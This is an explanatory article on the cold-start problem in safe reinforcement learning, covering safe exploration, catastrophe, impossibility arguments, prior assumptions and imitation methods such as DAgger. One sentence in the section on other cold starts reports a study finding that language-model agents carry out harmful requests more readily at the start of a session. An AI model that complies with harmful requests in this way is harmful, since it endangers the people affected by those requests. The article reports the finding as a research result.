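# The cold-start problem: how learning systems can stay safe before anything is known

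## What the cold-start problem is

In research on safe machine learning, the cold-start problem is the need to act safely before there is any data on which actions are safe. It arises in systems that learn from the results of their actions, such as a robot that improves its movements or a program that adjusts a factory's controls. These systems have to take their first actions before they have any results to learn from.

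A heater with a dial is about the simplest case of the cold-start problem. A controller has to learn to keep a room warm with the heater, but the heating element burns out above some unknown setting. To find out which settings are safe, the controller needs readings from different settings, which it can get only by turning the dial. Leaving the dial at zero protects the element but yields no readings, even after a year. A reading just past the limit would show where the limit is, but taking it would burn out the element.

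Turning the dial up a little at a time is sensible, but it assumes that the lowest setting is harmless and that each setting behaves much like the one just below it. No reading has yet supported either assumption. Some assumption of this kind always has to come from outside the data, because an untried action may lead to lasting reward or ruin, and we can't tell which from an empty record.

### The vocabulary of learning agents

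Most work on the problem uses the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards. At each step the agent observes the state, which is its current situation, and takes an action. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. For the heater, the state might be the temperature of the room and the condition of the element, the action a dial setting, and the reward a number that is higher the closer the room comes to the temperature its occupants want.

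Researchers usually model the world as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) writes the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s as P(s′ | s, a). The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The Markov condition limits what a designer may leave out of the state. If a heater's element wears with use, for example, the state must include the wear as well as the temperature, because both affect what happens next. At a cold start the agent does not know P, or knows it only roughly.

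Exploration means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. Exploitation means choosing the action that currently seems best. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simple way to mix the two is the epsilon-greedy rule, in which the agent takes the best-known action with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. Suppose ε is 0.1, the best-known action is harmless, and one action in five would wreck the machine. Each step then has a 2 percent chance of wrecking the machine, and the chance of a wreck within 100 steps is about 87 percent.

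More purposeful exploration can be worse. The R-max algorithm treats untried actions as if they were excellent, so on the heater it would turn the dial to the fatal settings because the controller has no readings there. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made this danger a topic of AI safety research by including it among five practical problems. Its example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

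For a long time researchers could ignore the problem because they trained most agents in games and simulators, where a crash does no harm. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected this to change because some things, such as interactions between people and AI systems, are hard to simulate and would push training into the real world. OpenAI designed the test environments in *Safety Gym* (2019) to measure progress towards agents that are safe even while learning, and gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Vignola, Lee and colleagues still call safe exploration a fundamental challenge that limits the use of reinforcement learning outside the laboratory.

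### Two other cold starts

The phrase is better known from recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. A film service has no record of a new subscriber's taste and no ratings for a film that has just come out. It can ask the subscriber to rate a few titles at sign-up, or show popular films and record the response. A bad first guess can waste someone's evening or lose the company a subscriber, but it still produces useful data, so a recommender can start by guessing. The heater controller also starts without data, but a wrong guess may destroy the heater and prevent the controller from learning any more about it.

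*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) uses the term in yet another sense, to describe how language-model agents carry out harmful requests more readily at the very start of a session than after a few ordinary tasks. This sense concerns how trained models respond to an empty conversation, not how a system learns which actions are safe.

### Four meanings of "safe"

A safety constraint is a stated limit that the agent's behaviour must respect. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) includes respecting such constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes" in its definition of the field. The "and/or" matters because it allows a method to count as safe even if it respects the constraints only during deployment. Researchers use the word "safe" to make at least four different claims, and a delivery robot that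 makes 1,000 trips while it learns the corridors of a hospital can illustrate all of them.

| Claim | Numerical instance |
|---|---|
| No violation ever | The robot has 0 collisions in the 1,000 learning trips and 0 on every trip afterwards. |
| No violation during learning, with high probability | The chance of even one collision in the 1,000 learning trips is at most 5 percent. |
| Expected harm within a budget | Averaged over many such robots, there are at most 2 collisions per 1,000 trips, learning trips included. |
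| Safe only once training has ended | The robot has 40 collisions in the 1,000 learning trips and 0 afterwards. |

"No violation ever" is the strongest claim. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) classify it as a hard constraint, an inequality that holds at every time step whatever the disturbance. They add that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. A guarantee of zero collisions therefore depends on a model of the hospital, and it no longer holds if somebody leaves a trolley where the model allows none.

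Brunke and colleagues state their high-probability safety guarantee for each time step, while the joint chance constraint that Wachi and colleagues describe limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in a whole run. The difference is large because small risks add up. A robot with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding collision on each trip, independently of the others, has only about a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 trips without a collision. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (Boole's inequality), so a designer can keep the total risk over a learning period of 1,000 trips at or below 5 percent by limiting the risk on each trip to 0.005 percent. This works even if the trips are not independent.

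With a budget for expected harm, the designer gives each bad event a harm score and limits the average total. An average does not show how the harm is spread. Two collisions per 1,000 trips could mean that every robot has two, or that one robot in a hundred has 200 and the rest have none. This hardly matters if the collisions only scrape a wall, but whoever sets a budget of 0.01 deaths per run should know that they are accepting an average of one death per hundred runs.

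A budget addresses the cold-start problem only if it applies from the start of learning. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) divide learning into episodes, after each of which the agent starts afresh. They allow the agent to perform poorly while it learns, but require that, with high probability, its expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first.

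Many learning methods do not guarantee safety during training. Wachi and colleagues tabulate nearly twenty algorithms that learn by interaction under an expected-harm budget. They credit only one with a guarantee during training, while several others have a guarantee only after learning has converged. A claim of "constraint satisfaction" in a paper may well apply only after convergence. This is partly because guarantees during training are much harder to prove. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), most theoretical results concern the final policy, and proofs about the earlier policies typically need something extra, such as a safe policy to begin from.

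Guaranteeing safety only after training does not address the cold-start problem, because the guarantee begins once the robot has enough data, and the 40 collisions happen before then. The other claims do address it, because they limit what may happen on the first trip, when the robot has no record of the building. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls the first goal "safe deployment", which permits violations during training, and the second "safe exploration", which does not. Safe deployment is a sensible goal when the training happens in a simulator or on a test track with nobody on it.

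### Recoverable harm and catastrophe

How much the learning period matters depends on the kind of harm it can do. A catastrophe is a harm that no later good performance can undo. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) applies the word to any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or the crash of a single robotic vehicle, so a catastrophe need not be large. Whether an event is a catastrophe can also depend on the circumstances. A burnt-out heating element is a small expense on a workbench with spares, but it may be a catastrophe in the only incubator of a remote clinic.

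Nearly all the theory of learning by trial and error assumes, often implicitly, that harm is recoverable. One form of the assumption is that the agent starts afresh after each episode. Another is that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other if it acts suitably. The heater breaks this condition because no dial setting can repair a burnt-out element. A third form is a limit on how bad any single reward can be.

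The usual measure of success also relies on this assumption. Regret is how much worse the learner did than a reference policy over the whole learning period, and the standard goal is for average regret per step to approach zero. If the controller destroys something worth 1,000 units on its first step and acts perfectly for the next million, its average regret is about 0.001 per step, which is excellent by this standard. Averaging the loss over a million steps is fair if the 1,000 units were spare parts, but meaningless if they stand for a person's life.

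Plaut and colleagues model the case where a catastrophe can't be repaired. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, provided none has happened before, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs instead of their sum. The product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the entire period, so a single payoff of zero makes it zero, and no later success can raise it. They compute it over the actions the agent takes while learning, not those of a final policy.

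Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, show how much harm one careless first action can do. Their agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or acts. Acting earns a reward of at most 1, but its losses are unbounded and may grow as the situation becomes less familiar. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar is infinite, there are cases in which any algorithm that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret. The condition is extreme, and real losses have some limit, but the theorem shows that the ordinary habit of trying everything once depends on later gains making up for early mistakes. Where they cannot, Liaw and Plaut argue for replacing optimism about untried actions with pessimism, which means judging an action by the worst result still consistent with what is known.

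This is why safety during learning differs from safety of the final policy. If harm is recoverable, a learner that makes mistakes on the way to a safe policy has wasted time and parts, and the policy may be worth those losses. After a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to benefit from it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the search for a good policy futile if it causes irreparable damage along the way. They also doubt that training in a laboratory, where every error is recoverable, removes the difficulty, because a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in the world that the laboratory did not contain. The agent faces a smaller cold-start problem in each of these situations.

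Pessimism alone would keep the heater's dial at zero forever, so a designer who wants a warm room needs some other source of knowledge. The natural order is to choose what to assume, draw on human demonstrations and past records, train in simulation, and only then explore the real system, starting from actions already known to be safe. A person can supervise the first real-world steps, and deployment can widen in stages as evidence comes in. The same order can guide the first deployment of a new AI agent, although researchers disagree about whether powerful AI can become safe through deployment and learning at all.

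## Choosing the assumptions that safety will rest on

No algorithm can guarantee a safe start without assumptions. The "Heaven or Hell" problem, which Plaut and colleagues use in their work on irreversible dynamics, gives a simple proof. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. The low reward is permanent, so it can stand for any catastrophe.

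Suppose the agent takes action 1 with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p. If action 1 is the good one, the agent fails with probability 1 − p. If action 2 is the good one, it fails with probability p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. Choosing by a fair coin toss makes the probability of failure one half whichever action is good, and no rule has a better worst case. Learning cannot help because the first action determines whether the agent fails, and more computing power cannot help because the data do not show which action is good.

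The worst-case failure probability rises with the number of options. If only one of k untried actions is safe, the agent's probabilities of choosing each action add up to 1, so at least one action has a probability of 1/k or less. If that action is the safe one, the agent fails with a probability of at least 1 − 1/k, which is 90 percent for ten actions. Even if nine of the ten are safe, an agent that doesn't know which nine has a worst-case failure probability of at least 10 percent, by the same argument.

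*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) gave an earlier version in terms of regret. The reward is 1 per step in heaven and 0 in hell. If each action is equally likely to lead to heaven, the expected regret over T steps is at least T/2, even for an agent that knows everything except which action is which.

Doing nothing is also an action, and it may or may not be safe. Leaving the heater's dial at zero is harmless in an office but could be fatal in an incubator. Real agents may seldom face even odds. If action 1 had a 99 percent chance of being the good one, the agent could take it and fail only 1 percent of the time. But the agent has no data of its own yet, so the 99 percent figure would have to come from another source.

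### Why one safe action may not be enough

Knowing one safe action lets the agent take its first step safely, but may not help it after that. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study a learner that must choose a safe action in every round. An unknown function gives each action a danger score, and an action is safe if its score is zero or less. The learner knows a set of candidate functions that contains the true one, and it can get a noisy reading of the score of each action it takes. They write that learning is impossible in this setting unless the learner starts with a set of actions that are safe under every candidate.

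Their algorithm drops the candidates that the readings contradict and takes only actions that are safe under all those that remain. A new action can join the safe set only when readings from actions already in the set have ruled out every candidate under which the new one is dangerous. In one of their examples, this never happens. Each action is a list of numbers, and its danger score is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The only action known to be safe is a list of zeros. Its score is zero whatever the weights are, so the learner can learn nothing about them by repeating it.

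Sridharan and Yoo derive a lower bound from this kind of trap. Suppose the learner knows the exact score of every action in its safe set, but every action outside the set is still dangerous under at least one remaining candidate. Suppose also that the best action in the set scores c less than the best action that is really safe. The regret over T rounds is then at least cT. If c is 0.1, the learner loses at least 100 units every 1,000 rounds.

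Suppose the heater's element is one of two kinds, a weaker one that burns out above setting 5 or a stronger one that burns out above setting 9, and the designer knows that settings up to 4 are safe. If the weaker kind glows brighter at setting 3, a test there safely shows which kind the heater has. If both kinds behave identically up to setting 5, no amount of testing at low settings can justify trying setting 6. For a finite list of actions, Sridharan and Yoo rule out this second case by assuming that any two candidates differ by some minimum amount on at least one action already known to be safe.

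A small range of safe actions can also be enough to start from. If the danger score is linear and every action within a distance b of zero is safe, the bound on total regret grows only a little faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The bound is inversely proportional to b, so halving the initial safe range doubles the bound.

In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Schiffer and Janson (2024) face the same obstacle in a control problem. A position x changes to ax + bu + w, where u is the control, w is random noise that averages zero, and a and b are unknown constants. The expected next position, ax + bu, must stay between a lower limit below zero and an upper limit above zero. The position could be the difference between a room's temperature and the temperature its occupants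 want.

In Schiffer and Janson's set-up, doing nothing (u = 0) is a safe first action whatever a and b are, because the system starts at x = 0 and its expected next position is also 0, which is inside the limits. But doing nothing teaches the controller nothing about a or b, because the new position consists entirely of noise. Schiffer and Janson say that without prior knowledge, no first action is certain to be safe for all values of a and b, but in their set-up this is true only from the second action on.

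By the second action the noise has moved the system, say to x = 0.5. If the limits are −1 and 1, doing nothing is now unsafe if a is 3, since the expected position would be 1.5. Pushing is no safer, because for every value of u some values of a and b take the system past a limit, and even the direction in which a push will move it is unknown.

Schiffer and Janson therefore assume a range for each constant and a known controller that stays inside the limits with a small margin. If the noise has a maximum size and the ranges are narrow enough, the designer can get this controller by taking any a and b in the ranges and setting u = −(a/b)x. With limits of −1 and 1, noise of at most 0.5, a at most 1.2 and b at least 1, their formula allows each range to be about 0.3 wide (ignoring a term that vanishes in long runs). An engineer can check a figure like this against measurements more easily than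 the bare assumption that a safe controller exists. As far as Schiffer and Janson know, nobody has worked out exactly how much prior information safe learning needs.

### How little knowledge is enough

Some systems can start without a known safe policy. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) considers a system that moves continuously under its controls and an unknown drift, the motion it would have with the controls at zero. The paper first proves that knowing the present state is not enough to guarantee safety, because when the system is on the edge of the safe region, whatever control the algorithm chooses, some possible drift would carry the system out.

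A history of any length above zero is enough. The algorithm works out from the latest movement how fast the system was going under the last control, which gives the combined effect of drift and control at that point. It then changes the control enough to turn the motion back inwards. In one simulation, the system started at 0.1999, just inside a limit of 0.2, with an ordinary controller that would have let it cross the limit. The new method kept it inside from the start, while rival adaptive methods needed more data before they behaved safely.

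The algorithm must know in advance which direction the controls push, along with upper and lower bounds on how strongly. Ray and colleagues illustrate this with a bicycle. Steering left turns it left, and the unknown stiffness of the tyres affects only how sharply it turns. However, the bicycle does not fully meet the conditions of their theorem, which also requires controls that can push the state in every direction. A single steering angle cannot do that for the bicycle's two state variables. The theorem also assumes no noise, a controller that reacts continuously, and corrections as strong as necessary. A real controller acts at intervals through motors of limited strength, so it could react too late or too weakly near the edge of the safe region.

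Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Zero-Shot Model-Based Learning and Control*, start with a randomly initialised neural network and one input that is safe at the first time step. Their controller keeps a wide margin from each limit and narrows it as the network's prediction errors shrink. They tested it in simulations of fast battery charging and of a car avoiding obstacles. One of their conditions, the "tightrope assumption", is that the safe courses of action do not all lie along a single narrow path, because that would leave the learner no room to explore. They admit that the full condition is difficult to verify for a given problem.

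Recent work still needs a known safe policy to avoid violations entirely. The algorithms of Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep expected costs within their limits, with high probability, under every policy they run from the first episode on. To do this, the learner must already know a policy that satisfies every limit with room to spare. It isn't enough for such a policy to exist. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits. If the learner knows the policy but not its costs, it can estimate them conservatively and still avoid violations. If it knows neither, the algorithms guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant, however long the learning lasts.

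### Assuming that errors are recoverable

Plaut and colleagues group the assumptions that avoid the Heaven or Hell problem into three families: all errors are recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or the agent can get outside help. Most learning theory assumes that errors are recoverable, often by building this into the definition of the learning problem.

Osband and Van Roy list several versions of the assumption that an agent can recover from its mistakes. In an ergodic process, every policy eventually leads from any state to any other, so the agent will recover even if it acts at random. In a communicating process, some policy leads from each state to every other, but the agent has to find it. A weakly communicating process may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good, whatever it does. All of these versions rule out catastrophes, meaning traps that a careful agent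 would avoid and a careless one would enter.

A reset makes errors recoverable by intervention. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines resets as interventions that return the system to a fixed state with certainty. Because resets are often costly, it also proposes judging algorithms by how many resets they use as well as by their regret. A technician who stands a fallen robot back on its feet performs a reset, and on a padded laboratory floor that may be all the recovery needed. But if the robot has fallen on somebody, the reset does not undo the injury.

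Dividing time into artificial episodes doesn't make harm reversible. Osband and Van Roy suggest that a day could serve as an episode in a model of a power plant's production. This suits production levels, which operators can set again each morning, but a boiler that cracks during one episode will still be cracked when the next begins.

The assumption can also enter through the measure of success. Some researchers compare the agent with a reference policy that starts from whatever state the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that enters Hell then counts as successful, because all actions there are equally bad and no policy could do better. Whether "no regret" implies safety therefore depends on where the reference policy starts.

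Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much, so they do not assume that every error is recoverable. They restrict the agent to policies that let it return to its home state with at least a chosen probability, δ, if it is recalled at a random moment. A helicopter learning to fly, for example, must be able to land safely whenever the trainer ends the experiment.

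The agent has to know which path leads back, not just that one exists. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, there are two equally likely worlds, each with a path home. The path goes through a different state in each world, so an agent that has left home cannot tell which way to turn. If a wrong turn is fatal, this is the Heaven or Hell problem again, except that it arises on the way back.

They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. Guaranteeing its return (δ = 1) was impossible. With δ = 0.98, the rover removed more than twice as much uncertainty about the terrain as a rover that explored without the requirement and soon got stuck in a crater. With δ = 0.70, it removed over four times as much as with 0.98,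 but a mission planner would have to accept up to a 30 percent chance that the rover could not get home.

These probabilities come from a prior belief about the terrain, which Moldovan and Abbeel based on height maps made from orbit. If the maps are wrong, a calculated chance of 98 percent may be wrong too, so the return requirement depends on prior knowledge. The same is true of later methods, such as the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), which visits only states from which it predicts it can return safely to its previous safe set.

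A return requirement also protects only what the designer has included in the state. If the state records only a household robot's position, the robot can break a vase, drive back to its charger, and still satisfy the requirement. Including the vase would fix this, but including everything would make every return impossible, because batteries wear and time passes. The designer has to decide which changes count as damage, and that decision is also an assumption.

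### Prior knowledge and outside help

Prior knowledge may be an initial safe set, a range for an unknown constant, the direction in which the controls push the system, or a map. It may also be full knowledge of the safety constraint, as when an engineer programs a robot arm with the exact joint angles that would break it. A designer who relies on prior knowledge rather than recoverability accepts that catastrophe is possible and uses the knowledge to try to keep the agent away from it.

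The proof covers only worlds that match the assumption. If the true value of b in Schiffer and Janson's system lies just outside the assumed range, the guarantee no longer applies, although a controller with some margin may still be safe. A wider range is more likely to contain the true value, but fewer actions are safe for every value in it, and if the range is too wide, no controller is safe for all of it.

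Many methods combine assumptions from different families. Plaut and colleagues cite work that assumes both a fully safe policy and periodic resets. Someone who notices only the first assumption might use such a method on a system that nobody can reset.

An agent that can ask for help can draw on a mentor's knowledge instead of its own. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues noted that very little theory existed for agents that get a single attempt in an irreversible world. They posed the open problem of whether such an agent could earn high reward while asking for help less and less often. Their later work shows that it can under certain conditions, even if it starts with no knowledge of its environment. One condition is that advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. The guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so an agent with a reckless mentor may learn to be nearly as reckless.

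### Accepting a bounded risk

If none of these assumptions is strong enough to rule out harm, the designer can accept a limited amount of harm, and sometimes has to. Schiffer and Janson point out that when noise has no maximum size, as when it follows a bell curve, no controller can guarantee that the position will stay within fixed limits, even if it knows a and b exactly.

Tolerating some harm can make learning much easier. Sridharan and Yoo show that if the total violation only has to grow more slowly than time, the learner may try any action that is safe under at least one remaining candidate. The learner that could only repeat its list of zeros can then try other actions.

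When Li and colleagues' algorithm starts without a known safe policy, it first runs an estimation phase to find one and may violate the limits during that phase, so the harm is likely to come early. Like an average, a limit on total violation also doesn't show how the harm is spread. A vaccine refrigerator that is ten degrees too warm once has the same total as one that is one degree too warm ten times, but the first is more likely to spoil the vaccines.

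Accepting some risk still requires assumptions, because someone has to show that the risk is as small as claimed. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the worst-case risk is at least one half, so a figure of 1 percent needs evidence from elsewhere. The source of the 1 percent also matters. If a thousand machines each have an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, about ten will fail. If 1 percent is the chance that an assumption they all share is false, there will probably be no failures, but there is a 1 percent chance that all thousand are at risk. Deploying a few machines first limits how many could be lost if the assumption is false.

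### Questions for a reviewer

For each assumption behind a safety claim, a reviewer can ask what is being assumed, who vouches for it, what evidence would show it to be false, and whether that evidence would appear before the harm.

| What the designer assumes | Who vouches for it | What would show it to be false | Would the sign come before the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dial settings cannot burn out the heater | The manufacturer, from tests of the same model | The element overheats at a low setting | Yes, if it heats up gradually and a sensor can cut the power |
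| A technician can restore the robot after any fall | Laboratory staff, from earlier falls | A fall injures someone or ruins a part they cannot replace | No |
| The rover can climb back out of a valley | Mission scientists, from orbital maps | The rover's cameras show a steeper slope than the map | Yes, if the rover looks before it descends |
| Steering left turns the vehicle left | An engineer, from the mechanics | The vehicle slides straight on | Yes at walking pace in an empty yard, but perhaps not at speed beside a wall |
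| A rule-based driving policy is safe | The operator, from its record on the same roads | Near misses or collisions | Only if near misses come first and someone records them |

An assumption can be tested only if it is worded precisely. "The heater behaves predictably" is too vague to check, but "each step of the dial raises the element's temperature by at most 20 degrees" can be checked with a thermometer after every step.

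The timing of the first sign that an assumption is false matters most. If the sign comes early, the agent can switch to a fallback policy and the mistake may do little damage, provided that someone is watching for the sign and the agent switches before the harm occurs. If the first sign would be the catastrophe itself, monitoring cannot make up for weak evidence, so the reviewer has to judge the assumption entirely on what is known before operation begins. The reviewer has almost nothing to judge if the development team only states that it is confident in a policy. If the same policy has run similar pumps for six years without exceeding the pressure limit, the reviewer can inspect the records and see which conditions they cover.

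## Starting from human demonstrations and past records

Six years of pump records can supply an agent's first policy as well as support an assumption about safety, because they show what somebody did in each situation and what happened next. The agent can learn from them before it controls a pump, so its mistakes at that stage do no damage.

### Learning without acting

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label from a photograph. It needs only pairs of situations and actions, so nobody has to define a reward. Language models also begin by imitation, since pretraining teaches them to predict text that people have written.

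A clone can rarely do much better than its demonstrator. Offline reinforcement learning tries to do better by using records that include rewards to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, without further contact with the environment. Suppose a technician has run the heater at settings 1 to 4, and each higher setting made the room more comfortable. A learner that extends this trend will rate setting 9 best, although no record covers it. Trying that setting would burn out the element and reveal the mistake, but an offline learner can't try it, so its estimate stays wrong. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that such an error can also spread, because the learner calculates the value of each situation from its estimates for the situations that follow.

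The usual remedy is a form of pessimism, in which designers either keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower the estimated value of actions that the records do not support. A large enough penalty keeps the heater between 1 and 4. However, the penalty does not reflect where the danger is, so it discourages a harmless setting 5 as well as a ruinous setting 9.

### How small mistakes compound

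A cloned policy's actions affect what it sees next. If it lets a car drift half a metre to the left, the camera shows a view of the road that is missing from the demonstrations if the demonstrator never drifted. The next action is then partly a guess and may take the car further off course. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that because errors compound in this way, a clone that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations may make as many as T²ε mistakes in a task of T steps.

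The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can come at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and can lead to mistakes at up to T steps. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 mistakes, which allows a mistake at every step. The error rate would have to fall to 1 in 10,000 to bring the bound down to one mistake.

The actual number of mistakes is usually lower than the bound but can still be high. Suppose the clone has a 1 percent chance of erring at each step while on the demonstrator's path, and errs at every step after leaving the path. In a 100-step run, it then makes about 37 mistakes on average, rather than the one expected from its error rate on the records.

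More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cloned a person's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart. Training on more laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped from a distance, so the records did not show how to get away from an obstacle at close range.

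### Correcting the learner with DAgger

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) is Ross and colleagues' remedy. It collects the expert's advice in the situations that the learner gets itself into.

1. The expert performs the task while the program records each situation and action.
2. The program trains a policy to imitate the expert on these records.
3. The learned policy performs the task, either alone or with the expert controlling some of the steps.
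4. The expert gives the correct action for every situation that came up.
5. The program adds these answers to the earlier records and trains a new policy on all of them.
6. After repeating steps 3 to 5 many times, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The bound on the extra cost is now uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself meets and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, uTε is 1, so the bound is of order 1 instead of 100.

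This linear growth requires that some policy available to the learner imitate the expert well in all the situations that come up, and that the number of rounds grow roughly in proportion to uT. Most importantly, the expert must be able to recover from any mistake within a few steps, to keep u small. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as high as 100, and the bound is no better than before. The analysis also caps the penalty for each step at 1, so a fatal crash counts as at most 100 bad steps.

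DAgger involves exploration, because the learner visits new states while the expert is correcting it. In step 3, a policy with little training controls the vehicle, and the expert's advice comes too late to prevent a crash. In the kart experiment, the game put the kart back on the track after each fall. With one lap of training per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. On a mountain road, the first fall would have ended the training, so a designer who wants to use DAgger there needs a simulator or a person ready to take the wheel.

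The method is still in use. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard way to reduce compounding errors in robots, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies it to language-model agents.

### Later results on compounding error

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was a strong argument against plain cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that a different training objective, the logarithmic loss, can avoid it. This loss penalises the learner more heavily the less probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. The learner's shortfall then grows only linearly with task length, without any online corrections. The result requires a demonstrator who follows one fixed rule throughout and a learner whose possible policies include that rule. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari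 game, longer tasks did not make the imitation worse.

The demonstrator may well follow a rule that is not among the learner's possible policies. A robot with one fixed camera cannot copy a person who leans over to look behind a box. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning became much worse as tasks grew longer, while DAgger declined less, and suggested that this mismatch was the main cause. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) argues that a better efficient algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem in the worst case.

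A program that chooses from a short list of moves can match the demonstrator exactly, but one that chooses a steering angle is nearly always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these slight errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. Their result covers both cloning and offline reinforcement learning, provided the learned policy is smooth and deterministic.

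The proof resembles the Heaven or Hell problem. The learner faces one of two possible systems, and corrections that steady one would destabilise the other. It has too few records to tell which system it has. Doing nothing is stable in both but imitates the expert badly. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, doing nothing led to larger errors at first but did better in the long run than every policy they had trained. A designer whose system is stable by itself should therefore compare any cloned policy with a controller that does nothing.

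Action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, is one way around the result. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that a policy acting on delayed observations reduces compounding error as much as chunking does, which suggests that the benefit comes from predicting actions from earlier states. But acting on old observations can be dangerous, because a robot that takes ten actions a second and commits to eight at a time cannot react for most of a second if a child steps in front of it.

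Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's actions steady the system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies spreading the demonstrations in this way, along with chunking. This requires deliberately pushing the demonstrator off course, which produces the missing examples of recovery but also takes the demonstrator closer to danger.

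### What safe demonstrations leave out

Careful demonstrators avoid danger, so their records rarely show where it begins. As with the two kinds of heating element, a record of only low settings may be equally consistent with a low safe limit and a high one.

If a driver who wants the shortest route takes a longer one, something on the shorter route is probably unsafe. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns this idea into an algorithm. In the driver's case, the algorithm generates many routes that are shorter than the demonstrated one and respect the limits it already knows, such as how sharply the car can turn. It then divides the map into cells and looks for ways to mark some of them unsafe so that every demonstrated route avoids the unsafe cells and every shorter route crosses at least one.

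One example uses a grid of 25 cells, which has 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible maps. Four safe demonstrations reduce these to 256, and also considering the shorter routes that the demonstrator did not take reduces them to 3. No further task in this grid could show which of the three is correct, because no shortcut passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

The method can identify only the outer shell of an unsafe area, no thicker than the distance the system can travel in one step. Any shortcut through the middle also crosses the edge, so danger at the edge is enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided it. A complete shell would still keep an agent out of the middle, but the shell may have gaps, for example beside a long straight edge, where entering the unsafe area would not shorten any route.

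The algorithm also needs to know how the system moves and what the demonstrator was trying to minimise. If a driver made a detour to avoid a toll and the algorithm doesn't know this, it will mark a harmless road as dangerous. People also take imperfect routes, so in a test with human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its total for the quantity being minimised was less than 90 percent of the driver's. They gave routes between 90 and 100 percent a sliding probability of being unsafe. The resulting map had larger errors than the maps in their other experiments.

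*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) measured how much the available demonstrations limit later exploration. Using only images, simulated agents had to reach a goal by going around a block or through a narrow passage. They first learned a safe set from records of successful runs and deliberate collisions, then practised while that set restricted their exploration.

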